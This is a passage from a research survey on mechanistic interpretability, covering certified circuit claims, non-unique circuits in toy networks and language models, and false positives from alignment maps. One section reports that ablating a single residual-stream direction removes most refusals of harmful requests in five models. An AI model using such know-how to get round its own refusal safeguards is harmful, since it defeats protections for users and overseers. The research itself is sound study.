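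|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 656 |

These sizes are consistent with the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The swaps affect only the last position in the text and leave the rest of the model running, so they find the heads that carry the difference between the two prompts at that position. The three heads found in GPT-2 small are among those that Wang and colleagues identified as suppressing the repeated name.

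The last column follows from the information distance. For the claim that some pair suffices, D* is the divergence between the best pair's success rate and the pass mark. In the seed 21 model that is 0.963 ln(0.963/0.9) + 0.037 ln(0.037/0.1), or 0.028 nats per run, and the bound is 3.0/0.028, or about 106 runs. The certificate took a median of 528. Across the audits of this kind the cost was 3.5 to 19 times the bound, which the theory says an experimenter can approach only as α goes to zero. Close to the pass mark τ, a gap of Δ gives

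$$D^* \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{2\tau(1-\tau)}$$

so halving the gap quadruples the cost. That is why the seed 343 model, whose best pair clears the mark by half a percentage point, needed over a hundred times as many runs as seed 21.

Larger models vary too. Recalling a country's capital takes exactly two attention heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and exactly three in both the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions.

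As with the recurrent networks, this variation between models does not by itself show whether one model contains several mechanisms. However, in each of the five seed models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads scores above 0.9, which is evidence against several separate two-head circuits in the same model. It does not rule out degeneracy inside the pair, because an interchange intervention leaves any unswapped copy at its old value, so spare copies end up grouped in one set. In the copying network, for example, the only set that scores above 0.9 is a and b together, although either unit could do the job alone.

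### One witness or every rival

"At most three heads suffice" is an existential claim, so one working set of three establishes it. "No two heads suffice" is universal, so the researcher has to collect evidence against every pair, and a run on one pair gives no information about the others. In the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, He and colleagues used 100 runs to certify that three heads suffice for recalling capitals. Ruling out all 336 single heads took 800 runs, and ruling out all 56,280 pairs took 114,148. That is only about two runs per pair, because most pairs never succeed and two failures are enough to dismiss a pair at this pass mark.

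Establishing the existential claim can still take relatively few runs when the number of possible sets is enormous. The researcher can use any search method to propose candidates, as long as the evidence for each candidate comes only from runs made after it was proposed. The number of runs needed then depends on how early the search proposes a good set. In a study of seven instruction-tuned models, He and colleagues wrote down their claims and predicted how many runs each would need before starting. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using 32 to 45,329 runs each, and 89% of the run counts fell within the predicted range. In the three failures, the pass mark was 98% and the sets succeeded 98.0–98.1% of the time, which was too close to the mark to certify within the limit of 200,000 runs.

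Showing that a network has a second working circuit requires finding one and running a joint ablation to show that the two are independent. To show that a circuit is the only one, researchers must rule out every alternative, which is feasible for pairs of heads in a small model but hopeless for sets of ten or twenty. Most published circuits therefore support only the claim that at least one circuit exists, and a failed search for a second is weak evidence that there is none.

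Sampling error can also produce circuits that appear to pass. A common practice is to score every candidate on one batch of prompts and keep any that exceed the threshold. With hundreds of candidates, one often exceeds it by chance. When the best set in the GPT-2 models was actually half a percentage point below the threshold, this method still reported a sufficient set 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers guarantees for a single causal claim chosen in advance, and the certificates here extend those guarantees to a search over many claims.

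However, the certificates cover only attention heads at the final position, on prompts built from templates, and leave out the MLPs. They also address only where the computation happens. A certificate that three heads carry the answer does not support any particular account of the algorithm those heads run.

### How the pass mark changes the count

In the copying network, swapping either a or b alone gives the predicted output in 3 of 4 pairs. With the same data, a researcher with a pass mark of 0.7 would report two one-unit circuits, and one with a pass mark of 0.9 would report a single two-unit circuit.

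In trained models too, small differences near the mark can change the result. He and colleagues measured the seed 21 model at five checkpoints over the second half of its training, and its best pair of heads scored 0.958, 0.937, 0.944, 0.940 and 0.963. With a mark of 0.95, the circuit size goes from two heads to three and back to two, while task accuracy stays between 98.5% and 99.2%. One version of a six-unit recurrent network had three different sets of at most three units above 0.9, with success rates of 0.940, 0.932 and 0.902. A mark of 0.91 would leave two of these sets, and a mark of 0.935 would leave one. Because the network has only six units, the sets probably overlap, so even the count at 0.9 is poor evidence of three separate mechanisms.

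The most detailed example comes from a simulated nervous system rather than a trained network. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) studies a model of the fly's walking circuit with 4,604 neurons. Pugliese and colleagues had already reduced this model to 148 neurons: one that receives the stimulus, 144 motor neurons, and three interneurons between them, numbered 277, 617 and 1167. Mahdavi and colleagues kept the 145 input and motor neurons fixed, searched for other sets of interneurons that keep the rhythm going, and tested the resulting circuits on 32 new draws of the model's parameters. A circuit passes if the average drop in its rhythm score is no larger than a set tolerance.

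| Interneurons kept | Total neurons | Average drop | Passes at 0.05 | Passes at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 277, 617, 1167 | 148 | 0.017 | yes | yes |
| 277, 617, 86 | 148 | 0.078 | no | yes |
| Another four, without 1167 | 149 | 0.090 | no | yes |
| Any two of the original three | 147 | 0.912 | no | no |

At a tolerance of 0.05, the search found only one minimal circuit, the published one. At 0.10, there are at least three sufficient sets of 148 or 149 neurons. The table helps explain the extra sets. Neuron 1167 looks indispensable when it is deleted from the published circuit, but neuron 86 can replace most of its contribution. Whether this substitution counts as degeneracy depends on how much loss of function one accepts. Paclet and Duprat argued that a claim of degeneracy has to name a system, an output and a perturbation, and these results suggest that it should also name a tolerance.

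Which circuits pass also depends on what is averaged. The published circuit's average drop is small, but its score fell by 0.332 in the worst draw. If the drop had to stay within 0.05 on every draw, the only tested candidate to pass would be the published circuit with neuron 86 added, whose worst drop was 0.004.

"Only" should be read cautiously here, because Mahdavi and colleagues did not check all of the about 15 billion ways to choose three interneurons from the 4,459 available. They therefore have not established uniqueness at 0.05. Their certificates are also weaker than those of He and colleagues because they rely on resampling the 32 draws. A bound that made no assumptions about the distribution would add 0.216 to each average, too much for any candidate to pass at 0.05 or 0.10.

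### Which claims each kind of evidence supports

The information distance shows whether an experiment can settle a given claim, but researchers can still test one claim and report another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question: observational, interventional and counterfactual. Its example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

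| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observational: activations at a layer predict refusal | A probe can read refusal from that layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Interventional: changing those activations changes the refusal rate | Intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
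| Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model complied, a specific change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

In an annotation of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half had wording that a reader could take as stronger than the evidence allowed. In a typical case, a paper reports a patching experiment and then refers to "the" circuit. Patching can show that some components are sufficient, but not that they are necessary or the only ones.

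The refusal results of He and colleagues fit this description. For each of five models, they used 120 to 200 runs to certify that removing some direction from the residual stream stops refusals on more than 90% of harmful requests. Refusal rates fell from 65–91% to 1.4% or less. They conclude that refusals depend on one direction, but they certified only that at least one such direction exists and did not rule out others.

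Joshi and colleagues also treat necessity as a counterfactual claim and consider it very hard to verify, which seems too pessimistic for a neural network. As *Certified Interventional Fidelity* notes, the input and the intervention fully determine a network's output, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with a component ablated and see the result. That result depends on the replacement value, as the earlier comparison of zero and mean ablation showed, so a necessity claim has to name the ablation rule. The claim holds only for the prompts the researcher has tried or sampled from.

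## Counting every explanation of a small network

A computer can check every alternative to a circuit in a network with a handful of neurons, though this is infeasible in a large language model. Méloux and colleagues could therefore count how many explanations of their small logic networks, all multi-layer perceptrons, pass the usual tests.

### Four searches

Two of the four searches started from circuits. The first kept every circuit that gave the right output on all inputs with the rest of the network deleted, and the second collected every consistent reading of each circuit's neurons as logic gates. The other two started from algorithms. One looked for candidate algorithms that reach an IIA of 1, and the other looked for every mapping from an algorithm's variables to neurons that does so. A mapping is minimal if all of its neurons are needed to reach an IIA of 1.

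One network trained on XOR (true when exactly one of the two inputs is true) had 85 perfect circuits. They had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total. The network also had 159 perfect minimal mappings.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the network's hidden layers, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to about 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced these numbers. They also found more than one explanation for a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

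They conclude that the tests the field uses do not guarantee a unique explanation. They leave open whether researchers need one, since an explanation that supports prediction and control may be good enough. The counts do not show how many mechanisms a network has. The circuits, readings and mappings have to be considered separately because each kind had to pass a different test.

### Circuits that work alone

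Real duplicates are most plausible among the 85 circuits, since different parts of a network can each do the same job. But a circuit can pass this test without duplicating any other. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a toy network that shows why. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six units. Unit v₁ holds x₂, v₂ and v₃ both hold x₁, v₄ and v₅ both hold the XOR of x₁ and x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of units are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it always equals x₂.

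Of the 64 subsets of units, 16 give the right output on every input when all other units are deleted. How many of those 16 count as minimal depends on which of four definitions of "minimal" a researcher uses.

| Definition | Circuits that qualify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal: removing some particular unit breaks the circuit | 16 | v₁, v₆ |
| Locally minimal: removing any single unit breaks it | 8 | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
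| Subset-minimal: removing any group of units breaks it | 5 | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal: no working circuit is smaller | 1 | v₁ |

Three of the five subset-minimal circuits have no units in common: v₁ alone, v₂ with v₄, and v₃ with v₅. Each can do the task alone, but none is a backup for another in the intact network. If v₁ is ablated and everything else keeps running, the output is always 0, because the two remaining circuits each contribute x₂ and their contributions cancel.

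"Necessary" is ambiguous here too. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, distinguish units that belong to every minimal sufficient circuit from units whose ablation breaks the network as it stands. The toy network has no units of the first kind, but five of its six units are of the second kind. Enumerating circuits in isolation reveals only the first kind. Only joint ablation could show whether any of the 85 XOR circuits back each other up, and the criterion for a perfect circuit did not require it.

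Deleting the rest of the network also changes the inputs that the remaining units receive. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion and measured how badly it can mislead. They took circuits from earlier studies, swapped some components to make alternatives of the same size, and scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They then checked each circuit's answers on new prompts. On the year-completion task in GPT-2 small, the less accurate circuit scored better in 4.4% of pairs when they filled in the excluded parts with values from other prompts. With zeros instead, this rose to 53.4%, and the better-scoring circuit was then on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate.

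Part of that gap may come from how accuracy was measured, because Geng and colleagues always used resampled values on the new prompts. But they also restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 of the more persistent errors, and this reversed the wrong preference in 96 of them. The changes to the rest of the model were therefore at least partly responsible for the errors. Since the XOR circuits ran with everything else deleted, some of the 85 may work only under conditions that never occur in the real network.

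### Readings of one circuit

The 45,543 readings are much weaker evidence of multiple mechanisms. If the readings of each circuit really conflict, at most one per circuit, or 85 in total, can be true, so at least 99.8% of them are false.

So many readings can be consistent because activations are continuous, while logic values are only 0 or 1. To read a neuron as a logic gate, a researcher has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. One example is an XOR circuit with two hidden neurons that outputs 1 when h₁ − 2h₂ is above 0.5.

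| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One researcher counts h₁ as true at 1 or above and h₂ as true only at 1, so h₁ is an OR gate, h₂ is an AND gate, and the output is "OR but not AND". Another counts h₁ as true only at 2 and h₂ as true at 0.1 or above, which makes h₁ the AND gate and h₂ the OR gate. Both readings fit every activation and every output in the table.

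Interchange interventions on h₁ distinguish the two readings. The first reading predicts the output correctly for all 16 pairs of base and source, and the second for only 6. For example, with (0, 0) as base and (1, 1) as source, h₁ becomes 2 while h₂ stays at 0, so the circuit outputs 1. The first reading predicts this, but the second predicts 0 because it assigns the OR gate to h₂.

The circuit-first search required a reading to be consistent with the circuit, a weaker requirement than surviving swaps. Most of the 45,543 readings seem to have qualified only because this criterion was permissive, so quoting the figure as a number of mechanisms would be a mistake.

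### Mappings that survive every swap

The 159 mappings passed a harder test that ordinary duplicates fail. As in the copying network, two working copies of a bit side by side cannot both be perfect locations for it, because swapping one leaves the other at its old value.

One network can still have several perfect mappings. The same variable may pass through successive layers of a single chain, and each layer is then a correct location for it. Two algorithms may also describe different steps of one computation. In the two-neuron XOR circuit, an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is OR has an IIA of 1 at h₁, and one whose only intermediate variable is AND has an IIA of 1 at h₂. Both algorithms are correct, but each describes only part of the circuit.

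Unusual wiring can also produce perfect parallel locations. In the toy network of Hadad and colleagues, swapping in the source's values for v₁ alone, for v₂ and v₄ together, or for v₃ and v₅ together always makes the output equal the source's x₂. Three copies combined by an odd-or-even rule behave this way, but two cannot.

The figure of 159 may therefore include correct partial descriptions along with false ones. Compared with the count of readings, it is better evidence that several explanations of a network can each be right about something, but it is poor evidence of interchangeable mechanisms.

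### Why the counts rise and fall

Wider networks have room for real duplicates, which would increase the number of explanations, but they also have many more candidates to search. In a fully connected network with two inputs, two hidden layers and one output, going from two neurons per hidden layer to five raises the number of connections from 10 to 40 and the number of possible subsets from about a thousand to about a trillion. The number of perfect circuits could therefore rise ten-thousandfold while the share of candidates that pass falls sharply.

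A logic function of two inputs is also an easy test to pass. It has four input cases and so only 16 possible truth tables, and a subset of the network that computes something unrelated can easily match the right one by chance. A circuit that has to compute two functions at once must match the one correct pair of truth tables out of 256. This would reduce the number of perfect circuits in networks trained on several tasks even if they had as many spare components as networks trained on one. Training on more tasks could also leave fewer spare components, so the fall in the counts could come from either effect or both.

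*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, varied training conditions to see what makes equivalent circuits appear. It also used small multi-layer perceptrons and logic tasks. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, in line with the earlier result. L1 regularisation, which pushes a network towards using fewer connections, and orthogonalisation, which pushes it towards less overlapping ones, correlated only weakly with uniqueness. L1 regularisation penalises every nonzero weight, so it would probably have helped more if weak leftover connections accounted for most of the extra circuits.

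Task difficulty strongly predicted the number of explanations. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway while the circuits became more redundant. The number of circuits can evidently rise as the number of pathways falls, which is hard to reconcile with treating each perfect circuit as a mechanism. Results from the simplest tasks, where circuits are easiest to enumerate, may therefore exaggerate how non-unique explanations are in networks trained on harder tasks.

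### Trying to break a tie

A natural next step is to apply stricter tests to two tied circuits until one fails. The blog series "Which Circuit is it?", whose fourth post is *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, does this with a small XOR network. The network has two hidden layers and uses the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. The series first groups circuits by the neurons they keep, then takes the circuit with the most connections from each group. Several sets of neurons give perfect outputs on the four ideal inputs, and many of these sets are not contained in one another. The two leading candidates are labeled 34 and 44.

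| Test | Result for circuits 34 and 44 |
|---|---|
| Four ideal inputs | Both perfect |
| Inputs with added noise | Both sometimes disagree with the full network; no clear winner |
| Inputs far outside the usual range, such as (0, 10) | No clear winner |
| Changing neurons inside the circuit, normal values | 34 tracks the full network slightly better |
| Changing neurons inside the circuit, extreme values | Both pass, as do most circuits |
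| Changing neurons outside the circuit, normal values | Both pass |
| Changing neurons outside the circuit, extreme values | Both fail, as do all circuits |
| Sufficiency and necessity by swapping values | Tied |
| Completeness and independence by swapping values | 34 alone has the highest score |

Which circuit looked better on noisy inputs depended on the measure. Circuit 44 seemed to follow the full network's raw output more closely on the input (0, 0), but circuit 34 agreed with its final yes-or-no answers more often. When the network was retrained with almost no noise, circuit 44 withstood noise better than circuit 47, while 47 did better on distant inputs. Some circuits got more right answers under noise than the full network did. The four ideal inputs had left the network's behaviour on other inputs largely unconstrained, so agreement with the network on those inputs was a poor way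 to judge a circuit.

Sampling noisy inputs also leaves the inputs between samples untested. Hadad and colleagues cover these with neural network verification, which proves that a property holds for every input in a continuous region. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network, give both the same input, and use a verifier to check that the outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. In their tests on image classifiers, tiny perturbations broke the circuits that sampling-based methods had found. Verification could eliminate candidates that agree with a network only at isolated points, but a proof of agreement would not show that the circuit is the part the network uses.

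Setting neurons inside the circuit to extreme values didn't help distinguish the circuits because every circuit passed, probably due to the tanh function. Raising its input from 0.5 to 1 raises the output from 0.46 to 0.76, but raising it from 5 to 10 changes the output by less than 0.0001. An extreme value in one neuron therefore pushes later neurons onto the flat part of the curve, where differences between circuits disappear. Every circuit failed when neurons outside it were set to extreme values, so these tests didn't help distinguish them either, although the failures do show that the excluded neurons can still affect the output.

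The explanations remained tied until the tests also covered the rest of the network. The fourth post divides the network into the circuit and everything else, then records one run on a clean input and one on a corrupted input. Each of its four scores depends on whether the experimenter copies values from the circuit or from the rest of the network, and whether they are copied from the clean run into the corrupted run or the reverse.

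| Score | Values copied | Copied into | A high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The circuit's clean values | The corrupted run | The clean output returns |
| Necessity | The circuit's corrupted values | The clean run | The clean output disappears |
| Completeness | The other neurons' clean values | The corrupted run | The clean output does not return |
| Independence | The other neurons' corrupted values | The clean run | The clean output remains |

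Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Circuit 34 had the highest scores for completeness and independence, so the neurons it leaves out have less effect on the output than those circuit 44 leaves out.

This pattern favours the weak-test reading for these two circuits. Two equal duplicates should tie on completeness, because each leaves the other in the rest of the network, where it can restore the clean output, but here one circuit did better. Circuit 44 can produce the right outputs on its own, but the evidence better supports 34 as a description of how the network produces them. That evidence comes from only one network and four inputs, and the earlier interventions separated the pair only slightly.

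A second tie remained among several versions of circuit 34 that keep the same neurons but different connections. All of them had the same four scores, although some are not contained in one another. This is expected if the experimenter overwrites whole neurons, because the same values are then copied for every version. The tie may then reflect the choice of intervention more than the network itself. Replacing the signal on one connection at a time, as ACDC does, could separate the versions. The fourth post suggests examining the weights directly instead.

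### Enumeration in larger models

The attention heads of GPT-2 small alone have about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, before counting MLPs or individual connections. An algorithm may not have to try them all, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that many searches for circuits are hard in the worst case. Even finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces a multi-layer perceptron's output on a single input is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network unless P equals NP. Many of these problems remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough. Trained networks may be easier than the worst case, and some weaker goals need far less computation. A quasi-minimal circuit can be found with a logarithmic number of tests, but that definition admits the most circuits, as the toy network shows.

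Researchers can still test every subset of a small group of neurons in a large model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose groups of 12 MLP neurons in language models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Some of the test questions required two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of the 12 neurons from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into a run on the longer question. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

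Changing the answer rarely required the full group. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

The 17 cases that look like degeneracy depended heavily on the model's confidence, which Yavuz measured as the gap between its raw scores for the two answers. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a gap below 4, and in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger gap. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact split deserves little weight. But simply adding up the neurons' effects would produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons does the same thing in every case, reducing the gap by 1. If the gap is 3.5, any four neurons change the answer, so there are 495 minimal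 subsets, and many pairs of them share no neurons. If the gap is 6.5, changing the answer takes seven neurons, so there are 792 minimal subsets, and every two of them overlap.

In Yavuz's data, a scaled sum of the single-neuron effects accounted for 84–90% of the variation across the subsets. This is evidence for many partial contributions rather than several complete mechanisms. The experiment shows which neurons can redirect an answer, but it doesn't show which neurons produce it.

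Another of Yavuz's experiments found many alternative subsets of neurons for an effect that had little to do with which capital was asked about. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%. For each question, between 15 and 306 minimal subsets achieved at least half of the full group's effect, and 8 of 10 questions had subsets with no neurons in common. Enumerating these subsets did not show that zeroing was a misleading test, but replacing the same activations with their values from other capital questions did. The replacement changed almost nothing, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The model's preference depended on the neurons being at their usual level, and there was no sign that they held information about the particular capital.

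An enumeration is exhaustive only for the candidates and the test it uses. Yavuz picked the 12 neurons mostly for their individual effects, which could miss neurons that matter only in combination, and intervened only at the last position in the text. Even if all the working subsets overlap, a separate mechanism may exist among the neurons that were never candidates. But if two working subsets have no neurons in common, neither is indispensable for that effect, whatever else the model contains.

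Researchers can find such counterexamples without a complete search. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports language-model circuits that perform well but share little structure, including one with only three connections, none of which is individually indispensable. Non-uniqueness therefore also occurs outside toy networks, although some of the variation between language-model circuits comes from the methods used to find them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leaves open whether non-uniqueness also affects circuits built from learned features, which researchers extract from activations and use in place of heads and neurons.

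## Tests passed by mechanisms that are not there

Researchers rarely know a trained network's real mechanism, so they usually cannot tell how many of the explanations that pass a test are false. Negative controls avoid this problem by applying the test where researchers know the claimed mechanism is absent, such as in a language model with random weights. Interchange interventions with learned alignment maps have failed several such controls, and which ones they fail depends largely on how flexible the map is.

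### Maps that can fit any algorithm

By learning rotations, distributed alignment search assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions in activation space. But networks seem to store some information in other ways, such as the days of the week around a circle. The underlying theory requires only that an alignment map be reversible, so that the experimenter can turn the swapped coordinates back into activations.

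Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if researchers allow every reversible map. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves the same task, some map gives a perfect IIA. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer (input-injectivity).
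- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it (output-surjectivity).
- The network has enough layers and units to give each variable its own unit in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights is input-injective with probability 1, ignoring rounding. In a small trained network, they tested 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations. Output-surjectivity can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but such failures seem rare in practice.

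The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. Since no two inputs share activations, the inputs can be numbered and the map can set every coordinate to the current input's number. With two coordinates, input 3 becomes (3, 3) and input 5 becomes (5, 5). If the first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable, swapping it from input 5 into input 3 gives (5, 3). No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map can convert it back into any unused activations. It is built to use activations that make the network output what the algorithm would output for input 3 with the variable's value from input 5. Output-surjectivity guarantees that such activations exist. Different mixtures need different activations to keep the map reversible, but there are infinitely many to choose from.

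The map therefore carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to produce the answer that the map selects. A perfect score under such a map is not evidence for one algorithm over another, because every algorithm that solves the task can get one. However, the theorem shows only that the map exists, not that gradient descent would find it or that a map fitted to some inputs would work on others.

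### Perfect scores on untrained models

To see whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps and tested them on the name task in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one variable, the order of the names. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA and the answer is the first name, Juana. If a swap changes the variable to ABAB, the answer should become Kristi.

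Models of every size reached an IIA of 100% with random weights, although they had learned nothing and so contained no mechanism for the task. The algorithm could also be aligned, though less accurately, with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which fail the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

No reversible map can make such a model pass on every pair. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the model gives its usual answer, which is often wrong. But a large random sample contains hardly any of these pairs, so they barely affect the score.

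The maps needed less complexity as training went on. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, and the results for its checkpoints depended on the map:

| Alignment map | When its IIA was close to perfect |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | At every checkpoint, including random weights |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | At most checkpoints, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Only later in training |
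| Linear | Only in the fully trained model |

The linear map's score roughly followed the model's own accuracy. This suggests that training creates something simple maps can find, and that the simplest map that works is more informative than the highest score. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They point out that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned part of the task too.

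The 100% result depended on test sentences that were new but contained the same names as the sentences used to train the map. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, even complex maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. The maps for the random model had apparently memorised how particular names affect its activations. The common practice of holding out whole sentences would not have revealed this.

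Non-linear maps also hid differences between layers that linear maps had found. In a small network that compares two pairs of objects, linear maps located the equality variables much more easily in the first layer than in the third. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly in all three layers, and over 80% in a network with random weights. The rival algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, stayed near 50% under every map. According to the theorem, a perfect map should exist for this algorithm too, if the network meets the assumptions. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it reached an IIA above 0.99 on those examples, but with 1.28 million it could not exceed 0.55. An algorithm can therefore fail the test even under a non-linear map, if the map has too little capacity to memorise the training data.

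### Networks with an algorithm trained in

A random network is an extreme control, since nobody would publish an explanation of one. Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that they had trained to do a task well using a known algorithm. The correct output depends on whether each of three pairs of objects matches. If p, q and r stand for the three answers, the output is "(p and q) or (q and r)", which always equals "q and (p or r)". They trained one network so that swaps in its second layer followed the first formula, and another so that the swaps followed the second. They then looked for both formulas in each network.

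| Formula trained in | Formula tested | IIA, linear map | IIA, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | The same | Perfect | Near-perfect |
| (p and q) or (q and r) | q and (p or r) | About 0.75 | Near-perfect |
| q and (p or r) | The same | Perfect | Perfect |
| q and (p or r) | (p and q) or (q and r) | About 0.65 | Perfect |

The linear map identified the right formula in both networks, but the non-linear map could not distinguish the two formulas. Someone who used only the non-linear map might conclude that each network runs two algorithms. A second mechanism could exist, since training guarantees only that one formula is present. But linear maps would have to miss it in both networks, and the results on random weights offer a simpler explanation.

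Researchers met the same problem earlier with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable on its own, and researchers never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. With interchange interventions, researchers may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly if they allow only linear maps, but they will find whatever variable they look for if they allow any map. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

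### A swap that opens its own route

Most published studies use linear maps, which cannot act as a lookup table of this kind but can still produce false positives. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that has three hidden units and outputs its input, x. The hidden units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit carries x, but the output does not depend on it. The second could change the output, but it is always 0. Only the third seems to carry x to the output.

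With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, swapping the activation along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap produces the source's output for every pair of inputs, so the direction gets a perfect score. Swapping h₁ alone or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1. The combined direction works because h₁ differs between the runs and h₂ affects the output, so the swap turns the difference in h₁ into a change in h₂.

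Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. In the name task, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on a signal about which name came first, which later heads use to choose the answer. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8, which lies between these groups, but Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for the signal there anyway. This MLP converts 3,072 activations into 768 output values, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the rest of the model, which leaves room for many directions like h₁.

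The table shows the average reduction in the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. At 100% the gap is gone, and above 100% the wrong name scores higher on average.

| What they swapped | Reduction in gap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
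| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than swapping the whole layer, which includes that direction. If the layer carried the signal, swapping all of it should have worked too. Most of the effect also disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot influence later layers. The same removal hardly changed the direction in the residual stream, and further experiments supported that direction's role.

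The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, so a researcher who used IIA with a high threshold would have rejected it. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded score because several components often contribute to the same task, and three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer. That is reasonable, but this example is a false positive only on the graded score, which is more lenient.

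The effect may also explain an odd result in fact editing, where researchers alter a weight matrix to change a model's answer to a factual question. These edits can succeed even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is approximately equivalent to a swap along a single direction, so it may also work by activating a dormant route.

### The dispute over "illusions"

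Makelov and colleagues call these results interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The two groups disagree partly about directions that later layers cannot read. A network may store a variable along a direction that has a component later layers cannot read, so such a component does not by itself make an explanation false.

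The three-unit network supports this objection. Its hidden layer can be described in rotated coordinates, with the supposedly illusory direction as one axis. The activation along that axis is x/√2, and the output weights it by √2, so this axis alone supplies x. Of the other two axes, one carries x but doesn't affect the output, and the other could affect the output but always stays at 0. The original route, h₃, is now the one that mixes a disconnected direction with a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. Both descriptions fit the network equally well, so no experiment on its hidden layer could show that one of them is the illusion.

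The same rotation is harder to defend in GPT-2 small, because it would have to mix an MLP's activations with those of the residual stream. These are separate parts of the architecture, which gives researchers a reason to prefer one description.

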